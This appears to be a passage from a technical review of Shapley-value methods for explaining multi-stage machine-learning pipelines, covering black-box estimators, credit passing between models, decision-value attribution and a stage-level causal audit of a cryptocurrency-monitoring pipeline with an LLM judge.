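| Independent | 0.775 | 1.0 | 0.0125 | 0.2375 |
| Conditional | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The conditional version splits the credit equally because each input can be worked out from the other. Chen and colleagues prefer the independent version for debugging because, like Sundararajan and Najmi, they object to crediting inputs that the model doesn't use. They also prefer it because researchers agree on how to estimate it from data, while the conditional version has at least half a dozen competing estimation methods.

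However, an independent fill-in queries the pipeline on unusual inputs. Two of the four combinations in this example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, never occurred in the past auctions. *ReShap* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the policies of learning agents, warns that naive masking of this kind can produce states unlike any the agent has encountered and make the attributions unreliable. Tests that alter inputs to check an explanation have the same problem.

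### How many queries an explanation takes

The number of combinations doubles with each added input. Pratama and Tseng's credit ensemble takes 17 inputs, so exact Shapley values for one applicant and one baseline would require 131,072 runs of the whole pipeline. With 100 baselines, they would require 13.1 million runs. *ShaplEIG* (2026), which proposes a way to choose the most informative queries, describes exact calculation as feasible only when there are few inputs and each evaluation takes little compute.

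Permutation sampling with 100 orderings would need about 1,700 runs for one baseline, or 170,000 for 100 baselines. The analyst can cut this to about 1,700 by drawing a new baseline at random for each ordering. The estimate stays unbiased, but the result from each ordering becomes noisier.

Better estimators give more accurate Shapley values from the same number of queries. The simplest improvement is *paired sampling*, in which the analyst queries each set of inputs along with its complement, where the actual and baseline values are swapped. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues explain why this helps by proving that the Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two outputs in each pair. In the two-ad example, the two credits add up to $1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and $x_1$'s credit minus $x_2$'s is $0.55 - 1.0 = -0.45$. These two differences determine both credits, so raising the bids at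 $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ by 0.1 each would not change the explanation.

Their own estimator, OddSHAP, fits a tree model to paired queries to find groups of inputs that act together, then runs a regression that includes those groups. They compared it with other estimators at roughly 100 queries per input. The table shows the mean squared error on three of their eight test cases. Errors are comparable only within a column, since each model's output has its own scale.

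| Estimator | Real estate, 15 inputs, 1,722 queries | Cancer, 30 inputs, 2,281 queries | Crime, 101 inputs, 11,126 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.0053 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP (improved KernelSHAP) | 0.00034 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR (tree-based) | 0.000013 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.00000051 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight models, although RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on the two neural networks. The tests may overstate both methods' accuracy, because the other six models were tree ensembles and both methods begin by fitting trees. Another estimator, which assumes that interactions involve at most four inputs, did very well on most of the tree models and badly on the networks. None of the eight models was a pipeline, and an argmax over a large catalogue of ads might well create larger interactions,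 so the error figures may not apply to pipelines.

The time per query matters more than any of these refinements. A tree ensemble answers 2,281 queries almost at once, but a pipeline that takes a second per run would need 38 minutes to explain one decision. Chen and colleagues report that passing credit from model to model is at least an order of magnitude faster. They also suggest that for high-stakes decisions it may be better to run methods with firm axiomatic guarantees to completion. This supports running all the queries when explaining a single refused loan.

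### Explaining an agent's decisions in bulk

A bidding agent makes too many decisions for sampling orderings for each one to be practical. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) reject per-decision sampling for this reason in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. The work for one situation doesn't help with the next, and all of it has to be redone whenever the agent's policy changes.

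FastSVERL trains two neural networks so that it can output Shapley values directly. The first learns to predict what the agent would do, on average, when only some of the inputs are known. In effect, it fills in the missing inputs conditional on the known ones, based on the situations the agent actually encounters. The second learns to produce attributions that fit those predictions, using the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP. After training, each explanation takes one pass through the second network.

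Beechey and Şimşek tested accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact Shapley values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. In larger versions, with 24 to 36 inputs and up to 280 billion states, the attribution network needed between 700,000 and 800,000 training updates. This number hardly grew with the size of the game. The true Shapley values can't be calculated at that size, so these runs show that training converged but not that the attributions were accurate. A variant that replaces the first network with single random samples roughly halved the total training time in the small game.

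The trained explainer goes out of date when the agent changes, which removes part of the black-box approach's appeal. Beechey and Şimşek tried updating it alongside an agent that was still learning. With one or two explainer updates per policy update, the error spiked whenever the policy shifted sharply, but with ten or fifty it stayed fairly low. Their experiments also involve only choices among a fixed set of actions. They expect the method to adapt to continuous actions such as bids, but haven't shown that it does.

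### Explaining the value of the decision

All these methods can explain any number the pipeline produces, including how good the decision turned out to be. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) addresses this last case for pipelines in which a model makes a forecast and an optimizer picks the best action given that forecast. The bidding agent's choice of ad has the same structure.

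Explaining the forecast alone can mislead. In the two-ad example, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.3 almost doubles ad B's click rate, from 0.1 to 0.19, yet ad A still wins and the bid stays at 0.5. Decision-Value Attribution, or DVA, therefore calculates Shapley values for the gain in decision value over a baseline decision. It comes in several forms, depending on what gets the credit:

- InfoDVA credits the inputs of the forecasting model.
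- DesignDVA credits settings of the optimizer, such as the capacity of a battery.
- JointDVA credits both at once, and an added interaction score shows which inputs and settings are worth more together than apart.

Each form can evaluate decisions using what actually happened (post-DVA) or the model's own full forecast (pre-DVA). In a pre-DVA example that covers the choice of ad but not the price of the impression, the model's full forecast at $(1, 1)$ is a value of 0.5 for ad A and 0.8 for ad B. Without either input the agent would show ad A, so the inputs are together worth $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. Knowing $x_2$ alone is enough to switch the agent to ad B, while knowing $x_1$ alone leaves the choice unchanged, so $x_2$ gets all 0.3.

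DVA isn't a pure black-box method, because it requires access to the numbers that pass between the stages. To represent absent inputs, it averages the forecasts over past cases and runs the optimizer once on the average, whereas a pure black-box method would run the whole pipeline on each case and average the final outputs. With the half-and-half history used above and neither input known, the average click rates are 0.45 for ad A and 0.25 for ad B. Under DVA's method, ad B narrowly wins and the bid is 0.85, while averaging the final bids gives 0.75. DVA may therefore credit inputs for avoiding a decision that the pipeline would never have made on any real case.

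Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tried DVA on two problems. For each, they used 25 differently configured tree ensembles as forecasters. In the first problem, the model forecasts the next day's hourly electricity prices in southern California from the weather and the day of the week, and an optimizer schedules a battery to buy low and sell high. In the second, the model forecasts emergency calls in 45 areas of Manhattan, and an optimizer decides where to station ambulances.

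To test the rankings, they restored inputs in order of their attributed importance and measured how quickly the decision value recovered. InfoDVA scored 0.63 on the battery problem and 0.80 on the ambulance problem (higher is better), while ordinary SHAP values of the forecast scored 0.48 and 0.66. The test used only 30 samples, and the confidence intervals overlap on the battery problem. Removing one input at a time and recording the loss needs much less computation and scored 0.60 on the battery problem.

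They also report that DVA predicted the effect of removing inputs far better than SHAP did, with an error of 36 against about 34,000 on the battery problem. That gap is weak evidence that DVA is better, because SHAP's numbers were in units of forecast prices and the test measured profit.

With three ambulance stations and a coverage radius of 2 km, the optimizer chose nearly the same locations whatever information the forecasting model used, so explaining the forecast would have been pointless, even though many calls remained uncovered. Doubling the radius from 1 to 2 km with three stations raised coverage by 44.7 percentage points.

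On the battery problem, wind speed stood out because in 44% of cases it improved the schedule according to the model's forecast but made it worse at the actual prices. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues wrote a rule for finding such harmful inputs on one year of data, masked the worst one in each model, and tested the models on the following 101 days. The rule found a harmful input in 23 of the 25 models, and it was wind speed in 22 of them. Masking it improved the decisions of 21 of the 23 models, by $1.63 per megawatt-hour on average. Choosing the input by its effect on forecast error instead gave more accurate forecasts but less profitable schedules. However, all the models used the same data and were tested on the same 101 days, so the 21 improvements are closer to one independent result than to 21.

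The ambulance problem also shows that sampling saves little computation when there are few inputs. Its inputs form eight groups, so exact attributions for 100 hours took 25,600 evaluations and about 25 seconds. Permutation sampling with 16 orderings used a third as many evaluations and gave the same most important group 96% of the time, but the individual values were off by 47% on average. Reducing that error to about 24% took nearly three quarters as many evaluations as the exact method, and KernelSHAP was about as accurate with the same number.

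### Whether black-box methods need access to every model

Black-box methods need outputs from every model in the pipeline, but they never need to see the models' weights. Chen and colleagues overstate the access required when they object that these methods fail if different companies own the stages, since companies won't share proprietary models. A bank that buys credit scores already gets outputs from a model it can't inspect, and a vendor could offer the same service for explanations.

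The objection still has some force, because the queries concern people who don't exist. To explain a score, the analyst has to ask what it would have been for someone with the applicant's income and another person's payment history. A vendor that looks up real people in its own records may not accept such a query, and the bank may not have the payment history it would need to alter.

The number of queries is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated lending pipeline with 22 inputs, explaining 1,000 applicants. Permutation sampling with 100 orderings per applicant would take about 2.2 million queries. This would be very expensive if a vendor charged per score, and a vendor worried about competitors copying its model from the scores would probably refuse. A regulator or an auditor with the right to query every stage could avoid these problems, provided that each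 company agreed to score invented cases.

Access to a model's internals does allow some explanations that are hard to get by querying. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, explain a decision by finding the smallest change in the situation that would make a given alternative better. In their example, a delivery route through Los Angeles is best at midday, and a company's usual route would be best in the early morning. When the forecasting model is a random forest, they write its trees into an optimization problem to guarantee that no smaller change would work. Somebody who can only query the pipeline can search for such a change but can't rule out a smaller one. For the two ads, the search is easy. With $x_1$ held at 1, the agent goes back to ad A once $x_2$ falls below 0.5.

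## The case for passing credit back from model to model

Credit passing explains the stages one at a time, starting with the last, and combines the explanations until all the credit is assigned to the raw inputs.

The main advantage is that each stage can use the explanation method that suits it. TreeSHAP uses the branching structure of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values quickly for a tree ensemble. DeepLIFT quickly approximates these values for neural networks. For a linear model, each attribution is a coefficient times the change in the input. TreeSHAP doesn't work on a merged model, and a black-box method doesn't use the structure that makes TreeSHAP fast.

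Working stage by stage also makes each problem smaller. Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes, so the work can become unmanageable as inputs are added. Chen and colleagues' simulated lender has 22 raw inputs. Three feed a fraud score, nine feed a credit score, and the other ten go into a bank's own model together with the two scores. Trying every combination of the raw inputs would take about 4.2 million runs of the whole pipeline for each baseline, while trying every combination within each stage would take $2^3 + 2^9 + 2^{12} = 4{,}616$ runs of a single model.

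Credit passing also suits pipelines whose stages belong to different companies, because each company can explain its own model and send the others only the results.

### The generalized rescale rule

Chen and colleagues call their method G-DeepSHAP. It extends DeepLIFT's rescale rule from the units of one network to whole models. For a pipeline of two stages, let $\Delta z_j$ be the difference between an interface value $z_j$ and its baseline value. Let $c_j$ be the credit that $z_j$ receives when the analyst explains stage two, and let $a_{ij}$ be the part of $\Delta z_j$ that the explanation of stage one attributes to raw input $x_i$. The credit of $x_i$ is then

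$$\phi_i = \sum_j a_{ij} \cdot \frac{c_j}{\Delta z_j}$$

The fraction is a conversion rate from units of $z_j$ to units of the final output. Suppose an applicant's credit score is 60 points below the baseline score, and this lowers the bank's estimate of repayment by 0.12. Each point below the baseline then lowers the estimate by 0.002. If a recent late payment accounts for 45 of the 60 points, it receives a credit of −0.09.

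For a longer pipeline, the same step repeats from the last stage to the first:

$$\psi^k = A^k, \qquad \psi^i = A^i \left( \psi^{i+1} \oslash \Delta f_i \right)$$

$A^i$ is a grid of attributions for stage $i$, with a row for each of its inputs and a column for each of its outputs. $\Delta f_i$ lists the changes in those outputs from their baseline values, and $\oslash$ divides one list by another, entry by entry. The final explanation is $\psi^1$.

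The rule works with any method that gives complete attributions for each stage. If the parts $a_{ij}$ add up to $\Delta z_j$, the raw inputs receive as much credit as $z_j$ had, so the total stays the same at every step back. Chen and colleagues suggest integrated gradients as another option. A stage can contain an argmax as long as its attribution method can handle jumps, as the Shapley value can.

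If an interface value equals its baseline, the rule would divide by zero, so Chen and colleagues set the fraction to zero in that case. This doesn't break completeness, because an interface value that didn't change has received no credit to pass on.

The reasoning behind the rule comes from a workshop paper by Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*. In a fully linear model, an input's Shapley value is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the change in the input. Passing credit back reproduces that sum exactly. The rule treats nonlinear stages as if they shared this property, so the result is an approximation. The result is still exact even if only the last stage is linear, because the Shapley values of a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the Shapley values.

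### Credit passing on the two-ad example

The explanation of stage two gave 0.5 to the ad's value $v$ and nothing to the click rate $p$. Stage one has only two inputs, so its Shapley values are easy to work out.

| Interface value | Credit from stage two | Change from baseline | Part due to $x_1$ | Part due to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $p$ | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

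All of the change in $v$ comes from $x_2$, so $x_2$ receives the whole 0.5. The click rate has no credit to pass back, so $x_1$ receives 0. The Shapley values for the pipeline as a whole are 0.025 for $x_1$ and 0.475 for $x_2$. These attributions are much closer to the Shapley values than the merged gradients were, and they add up to the full rise in the bid.

The missing 0.025 is the effect of $x_1$ through the click rate. When $x_1$ is switched on first, ad A's click rate rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the bid rises by 0.05. Ad B then wins with a click rate of 0.4, so $p$ returns to its starting value and the rule discards the change in between.

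A tiny change in the input makes the rule credit $x_1$ again, but too much. If $x_2$ is 1.01 instead of 1, $p$ ends at 0.403 and the rule gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.0375. The correct Shapley value is 0.025 in both cases. The credit is too large because the rule uses a conversion rate of 0.75 for $p$, the average of the bid's slope when the ad is worth 1 (0.5) and when it is worth 2 (1.0). But $x_1$ affects the click rate only while ad A is winning, and ad A is worth 1, so the rate should be 0.5.

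### Averaging over many baselines

The rule compares the input with one baseline at a time. With a set of baselines, the analyst repeats the calculation for each one and averages the attributions. Chen and colleagues prove that, for Shapley values with independent fill-ins, averaging the single-baseline values gives the value for the whole set.

Averaging the baselines first gives a different answer unless the model is linear. With the half-and-half history of past auctions, the agent bids 0.85 at the average input, while its average bid is 0.75. Explaining the bid of 1.0 relative to the average input would therefore account for a rise of 0.15 instead of 0.25.

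A single baseline can also hide inputs that matter. Chen and colleagues explained how a network classified small colour photographs of a black plane, a black horse and an ostrich. With an all-black image as the baseline, the dark pixels received little credit, because a pixel that equals its baseline value has no change to explain. The dark pixels received a large share of the credit when the baselines were 1,000 random training images. The researchers found that 1,000 baselines were enough for consistent attributions.

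They recommend choosing baselines by clustering people on traits they can't change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with their own cluster. This makes sense for a doctor looking for risks a patient can reduce. In lending, it could hide discrimination, because an applicant's age gets almost no credit when the baselines are all about the same age as the applicant.

### How a bank and its score providers would share the work

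A consumer score is a model's prediction about a person's behaviour that a company sells to others. Credit scores are the oldest kind, and newer kinds include fraud scores and health risk scores. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which found that one data broker had 3,000 data segments on nearly every American consumer. They also warn that many newer scores fall outside existing US credit laws and can introduce discrimination through inputs that correlate with race.

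A bank that explains only its own model can tell an applicant that a low credit score hurt the application, but not what lowered the score. Credit passing would fill this gap as follows:

1. The companies agree on a set of reference people to serve as baselines. Each company needs its own records on all of them.
2. The bank explains its model's output in terms of its own inputs and the two scores, once for each reference person.
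3. It sends each provider the credits for that provider's score.
4. The provider explains the difference between the applicant's score and each reference person's score, and uses the rule to convert those attributions into credits for its own inputs.
5. The provider averages the credits over the reference people and returns them to the bank, which adds them to its own part of the explanation.

The providers never score invented applicants for an outsider, which avoids a difficulty with black-box methods. They may still combine one person's income with another's payment history when explaining their own models, but those queries stay inside each company.

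The exchange reveals something about each model. A provider can tell from the credits how strongly the bank's model responds to its score, and a bank that collects explanations for thousands of applicants could learn a good deal about the score. The bank can check that the returned credits add up to what it sent, but a provider that moved credit from a sensitive input to a harmless one would pass that check. An auditor looking for discrimination would therefore need a way to verify the providers' explanations. Chen and colleagues held all the models in their experiment, so they did not test the exchange between separate companies.

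### The experiments on pipelines

Most of the experiments use an ablation test. The analyst takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, replaces them with average values, and measures how far the output moves. A larger move in the expected direction means a better ranking. The comparison methods are KernelSHAP, LIME and IME (a sampling method for Shapley values).

In the image experiment, a network learned to recognise all ten handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues removed its final layer and fed the 100 features underneath into boosted trees, an ensemble in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The trees classified each digit as zero or not zero, with a test accuracy of 0.998. For each comparison, the researchers explained five images against 100 baseline images and then replaced the top 10% of pixels. They repeated this 20 times with new images.

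In another experiment, Chen and colleagues explained a model's errors. A model's loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, depends on the prediction and the true outcome, so it can serve as the last stage of a pipeline. They trained boosted trees to predict deaths from US health survey data for 1999 to 2008 and tested them on data for 2009 to 2014. They then planted an error by recording body weight in pounds instead of kilograms in the last two survey cycles.

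The error lowered the model's AUC only from 0.868 to 0.860. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Attributions of the predictions had much the same shape as in the training data, so the error would have been easy to miss. In the attributions of the loss, weight stood out as a cause of wrong predictions, but only among people who died. The model treats higher weight as protective, so among survivors the error only made its correct predictions more confident.

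The simulated lender uses homeowners' anonymised applications for a line of credit, and the outcome is whether they repaid within two years. The fraud score comes from boosted trees, the credit score from a neural network, and the final prediction from a second boosted tree model. The final model's test AUC is only 0.681. Chen and colleagues explained 1,000 applicants with 100 baselines and replaced the top five of the 22 inputs.

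The 2019 workshop paper had already tested the idea on a recurrent network whose output went into boosted trees, with 60 simulated inputs in tightly correlated groups of three. The table gives the results of all four comparisons.

| Pipeline | Speed of credit passing | Ablation result |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network into trees (2019) | Generally fewer model evaluations than KernelSHAP and IME | Slightly better than both |
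| Image network into trees (2022) | About 10 times faster than all three methods | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME |
| Trees into loss (2022) | About 100 times faster than all three | Best for inputs that lower the loss, close to the best for those that raise it |
| Two scores into a bank model (2022) | Several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME, about 10 times faster than LIME | Close to KernelSHAP and IME, much better than LIME |

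These results make a good case for credit passing as a fast way to find the most important inputs. Its speed advantage depends on how many samples the other methods use, which was 100,000 each in the image experiment. Newer estimators such as OddSHAP need fewer queries for the same accuracy, so the gap has probably narrowed since 2022. The ablation tests mainly check how inputs are ranked, so an explanation could pass them and still get the size of each contribution wrong, which matters if a lender has to say how much a late payment counted.

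For the lender, passing the credit back revealed inputs hidden behind the scores. The fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest credit account, and the credit score relied heavily on the time since the last missed payment. Oddly, a shorter time since a missed payment counted in the applicant's favour. This may result from how the data represent people who never missed a payment, and a developer would want to investigate it.

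The lender is a rough imitation of a real one. The "fraud" model learned to predict repayment risk, because the data contain no fraud. The bank's model also learned from scores that the two other models gave to their own training data. Pratama and Tseng avoid this shortcut because it makes the final model rely too heavily on such scores. The importance of the two scores in this pipeline may therefore be exaggerated.

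Credit passing also produces attributions at every interface without extra computation. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues combined five neural networks that predict mortality. When boosted trees combined their predictions, a high risk estimate from one network lowered the combined estimate. Attributions to the raw inputs alone would not have shown this.

### Bias, and why the choice of interface matters

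G-DeepSHAP gets the two-ad example wrong because it is a biased estimator of the Shapley value. Permutation sampling gets closer to the correct answer as the number of orderings grows, but credit passing has no setting that reduces its bias in this way. Adding baselines removes only the noise from choosing them. Chen and colleagues accept the bias in return for speed.

They do describe a way to reduce it within neural networks. The rescale rule treats all the inputs to a unit as one block, calculates the block's credit, and divides it in proportion. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule uses two blocks, one for inputs that push the unit up and one for inputs that push it down. More blocks would bring the result closer to the Shapley values, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of blocks. In the 2019 paper, a variant of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact Shapley values of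 a small four-input function than the rescale rule did.

A pipeline with several interface values has another source of error, because stage one's explanation treats each value separately. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that the usual Shapley axioms require a separate explanation for each output of a model. In the two-ad example, $v$ and $p$ change together when the agent switches ads. This connection affects the bid because stage two multiplies $v$ and $p$, but separate explanations lose it.

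The explanation also depends on which numbers the engineers chose to pass between the stages. Suppose stage one of the two-ad example passes on $v$ and the expected worth $w = vp$, instead of $v$ and $p$. Stage two then bids $0.3v + 0.5w$, which equals the original bid for every input. Explaining stage two now gives 0.3 to $v$ and 0.2 to $w$. Passing these credits back gives 0.025 to $x_1$ and 0.475 to $x_2$, which are exactly the Shapley values because stage two is now linear.

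| Numbers passed to stage two | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ and $p$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| $v$ and $vp$ | 0.025 | 0.475 |

G-DeepSHAP is therefore not implementation invariant, a weakness it shares with DeepLIFT. For a lender, a software change that affects no decision could change the reasons given to applicants. If engineers can choose the interface, a practical remedy may be to choose numbers that make the later stages as close to linear as possible.

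Chen and colleagues say their method may be more appropriate for debugging models and finding patterns that deserve a closer look. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest either running an axiomatic method to completion or using models simple enough to interpret directly, but they add that neither may be feasible when different companies own the models. This caution applies to consumer lending, which is a high-stakes use and also their main example of a pipeline that needs credit passing.

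A company that owns all its stages can instead use Generalized Integrated Gradients, which Merrill, Ward, Kamkar and colleagues (2019) developed at ZestFinance, a lending software company. The method extends integrated gradients to models that combine neural networks and decision trees. Merrill and colleagues prove that it is the only correct method under a small set of axioms. Chen and colleagues object that adding up contributions along a path can be slow or imprecise, and that the results aren't the Shapley values they want to estimate.

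Some software passes credit back with cruder rules. CaTabRa's documentation page *Explanations* describes how this tool for tabular data explains a model and then carries the credit back through the steps that prepared its inputs. Rescaled inputs keep their credit, and inputs that an earlier step dropped get zero. When a step has mixed several inputs linearly, CaTabRa divides the credit by the size of the coefficients and ignores the input values in the case being explained. An input that equals its baseline value can therefore receive credit. The attributions may also no longer add up, according to the page. For steps that it can't reverse, CaTabRa uses KernelSHAP instead.

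G-DeepSHAP appears to have few direct successors from 2025 and 2026. *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* (2025) found little agreement between different ways of calculating Shapley values, even for highly accurate predictions. Although the study was not about pipelines, its result is a reason for caution about combining different methods across stages. It recommends checking explanations with an alternative method. A developer who owns every stage could do this by comparing credit passing with a black-box method on a few cases.

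### Explaining one upstream model for many tasks

Many companies train one large model to turn each item of raw data into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the item, and then train many small models that take the embedding as input. Explaining each pairing of the large model with a small one from scratch repeats most of the work. *Task-Agnostic Graph Explanations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes explaining the upstream model once, in a form that any downstream model can use.

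TAGE explains networks that process graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. For each downstream model, it calculates the slope of the predicted class's probability with respect to every number in the embedding, and keeps the positive slopes as importance weights. A separate network, the embedding explainer, uses these weights to score the links in the graph, and the highest-scoring links form the explanation.

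The embedding explainer has to work for tasks that don't exist yet, so it trains on random importance weights. For each set of weights, it learns to select a part of the graph whose embedding preserves as much information as possible about the original embedding, especially about the numbers with high weights.

Xie and colleagues compared TAGE with PGExplainer, which needs a separate explainer for each task. They measured fidelity, which is how much the predicted class's probability drops after removing the links that the explanation marks as important.

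| Molecule task | PGExplainer, trained on that task | TAGE, one explainer for all |
|---|---|---|
| BACE | 0.252 | 0.378 |
| HIV | 0.473 | 0.595 |
| BBBP | 0.182 | 0.193 |
| SIDER | 0.444 | 0.521 |

The scores varied widely between molecules, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.4, and the comparison used the higher of each method's scores on the two classes. On molecules, a PGExplainer trained for one task was nearly useless for the others. On a shopping network, however, a PGExplainer trained to explain fraud predictions about buyers scored 0.55 on sellers, while one trained on sellers scored 0.32 and TAGE scored 0.65.

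The time saving is clearer. For 121 protein tasks, Xie and colleagues estimate 0.83 days for TAGE, 10.7 days for PGExplainer, and 28 days for GNNExplainer, an older method that trains a new explainer for every case. Almost all of the saving comes from training once, since TAGE is slightly slower than PGExplainer at producing explanations after training.

Like credit passing, TAGE works backward through the models, but its scores rank the links in a graph and don't add up to the change in the output. It also relies on the slope at the actual input, so it can miss an embedding number whose effect has levelled off. Xie and colleagues warn that the explainer may be biased if new data differ from its training data, and that complicated tasks may need a larger explainer or extra training for each task.

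## The case for asking which stage decided

An engineer repairing a pipeline needs to know which part to change, and credit for the raw inputs doesn't identify that part. In the two-ad example, black-box querying gives $x_2$ a credit of 0.475 for the higher bid. If the bid is too high, that credit is compatible with a fault in the click-rate estimate for ad B, in the rule that picks the ad, or in the rule that sets the bid. A bank that wrongly freezes a customer's account has the same problem when it has to explain what went wrong.

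A small experiment suggests that stage-level information helps people find faults. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis on the limits of AI systems, Guo (2026) asked 32 practitioners to diagnose a system that retrieves documents and writes answers from them. The system had two planted faults. Nine of the 11 people who saw separate scores for each stage found both, compared with three of the 11 who saw scores that combined the stages and four of the ten who saw no scores. The scores measured quality rather than attributing decisions to stages, so the experiment supports such attribution only indirectly.

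Guo also proves that no single continuous score can identify which of several stages is at fault. For example, good retrieval followed by poor writing can earn the same score as poor retrieval followed by good writing.

### Replacing a stage's output

The basic method is to replace a stage's output with a *neutral output*, a fixed value that represents the stage doing nothing, and then run the later stages as usual. If the decision changes, the stage made a difference. The analyst must be able to read and overwrite the values passed between stages, but doesn't need access to gradients or weights.

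In the two-ad example, the agent picks ad A at the baseline, so ad A is a natural neutral output for the choice of ad. With the choice fixed at ad A, the bid at $(1,1)$ is $1 \times (0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.55$. The actual bid was 1.0, so the choice accounts for 0.45 of the rise from the baseline. The other 0.05 comes from the increase in ad A's click rate from 0.4 to 0.5.

But the choice and the click rates interact. The next table gives the bid for each combination, including ad B with its baseline click rate of 0.1, a combination the agent would never produce by itself.

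| Click rates taken from | Bid with ad A | Bid with ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Input (1,1) | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Switching to ad B adds 0.45 to the bid at the actual click rates but 0.20 at the baseline rates. The Shapley value averages over both orders, which gives 0.325 to the choice of ad and 0.175 to the click rates. An advertiser who wants to know what the agent would have bid for ad A on this occasion needs the 0.45, because the 0.325 is the choice's share of the whole rise.

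Replacing an entire stage reveals less in this pipeline. The bid is 0.5 whether stage one returns its baseline values or stage two returns its baseline bid. Each stage accounts for the full rise because everything passes through both. Stage replacement is more useful when stages can overrule or bypass one another.

### An audit of a cryptocurrency monitor

*Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits a pipeline of that kind. The pipeline monitors Bitcoin transactions for money laundering and other crime, using the public dataset Elliptic++. One model gives each transaction a risk score, and another scores the wallets linked to it. Two software agents gather evidence and look up regulations. A language model, the *judge*, then decides whether to flag the transaction.

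Two other components can change the judge's verdict. A *gate* cancels a flag if the cited regulations don't support it. An *override*, a fixed rule, flags the transaction anyway if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90. An analyst who reads the pipeline's justification, with its citations, could easily assume that the judge made the decision.

When their outputs are neutral, the judge abstains, the gate lets every verdict through, and the override never fires. With these neutral outputs in place, Chaughule and colleagues measured three things.

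A stage is a *but-for cause* of a decision if replacing its output alone changes that decision. This test fails when either of two stages would have produced the flag without the other, because replacing just one output changes nothing. The audit therefore uses a degree of responsibility, $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other stages whose outputs have to change before replacing this stage's output would change the decision. For example, in an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The full definition adds conditions on which changes count.

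**Average credit** is the Shapley value with stages in place of inputs. For each set of stages, the analyst measures the probability of a flag when those stages run normally and the others return their neutral outputs. Credit can be negative, as it should be for a gate that cancels flags. The auditors sampled the judge five times per case because its answers vary.

**Influence of an upstream signal.** Both the judge and the fixed rules can read the transaction's risk score. Let $Y(s_R, s_J)$ be the probability of the outcome when the rules read score $s_R$ and the judge reads score $s_J$. Changing the score from $s$ to $s'$ then has two separate effects:

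$$\text{direct} = Y(s', s) - Y(s, s), \qquad \text{indirect} = Y(s, s') - Y(s, s)$$

Unlike the direct effect, the indirect effect passes through the judge. Nobody could show two parts of a live organisation different scores for the same case, but this is easy in a program.

### What the audit found

The auditors used 120 cases, of which 80 were licit transactions and 40 were hard cases with links to suspect wallets. Only eight of the hard cases were themselves illicit. The table gives the average credit for a flag.

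| Cases | Override | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 licit transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The pipeline flags nothing when every stage is neutral, so the credits in each row add up to the share of cases it flagged, which was 0.587 overall. The override accounted for about 94% of that. The 95% confidence interval for the override's credit runs from 0.47 to 0.64, far above the judge's credit. The judge received credit only on licit transactions, where every flag is a false alarm, and the gate cancelled most of those flags.

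The single-case results are weaker evidence, though they look just as decisive. Among 160 stored runs, the override was a but-for cause in all 70 that ended in a flag, while the judge was one in at most six. But those runs predate the team's discovery that the server had been cutting off the judge's prompt. When they reproduced the fault with a short limit, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases, so it had little chance to affect the outcome. Chaughule and colleagues therefore attribute the override's dominance in the original runs to the design and the fault. The table above comes from a rerun with the full prompt.

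They also report the override as a but-for cause in 159 of all 160 runs. It hadn't fired in the unflagged runs, so switching it off would have changed nothing there. The count appears to include runs in which the override would have produced a flag if it had fired.

The third measurement showed that the judge's flags depended largely on the risk score. The judge flagged nothing at scores of 0.1 and 0.3, 15% of samples at 0.5, and every sample at 0.7 and 0.9. Yet the final flag rate changed by only 0.037, because the gate rejected nearly all of the judge's flags. The score had more effect on the decision to file a suspicious activity report, since a fixed rule requires a score of at least 0.70. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9 had a direct effect of 0.32 and an indirect effect of zero. Another 0.09 appeared only when the judge and the rules both received the higher score.

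Given these findings, it makes sense for an operator to start with the override, because a better judge would change few flags unless the gate also changed. In another test, on later transactions, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit cases and 18 of 48 licit ones. Every flag came from the override, and no threshold between 0.50 and 0.99 separated the two groups much better. The more common test, removing a stage and measuring the change in accuracy, would measure the stage's average effect but wouldn't identify what caused any particular flag.

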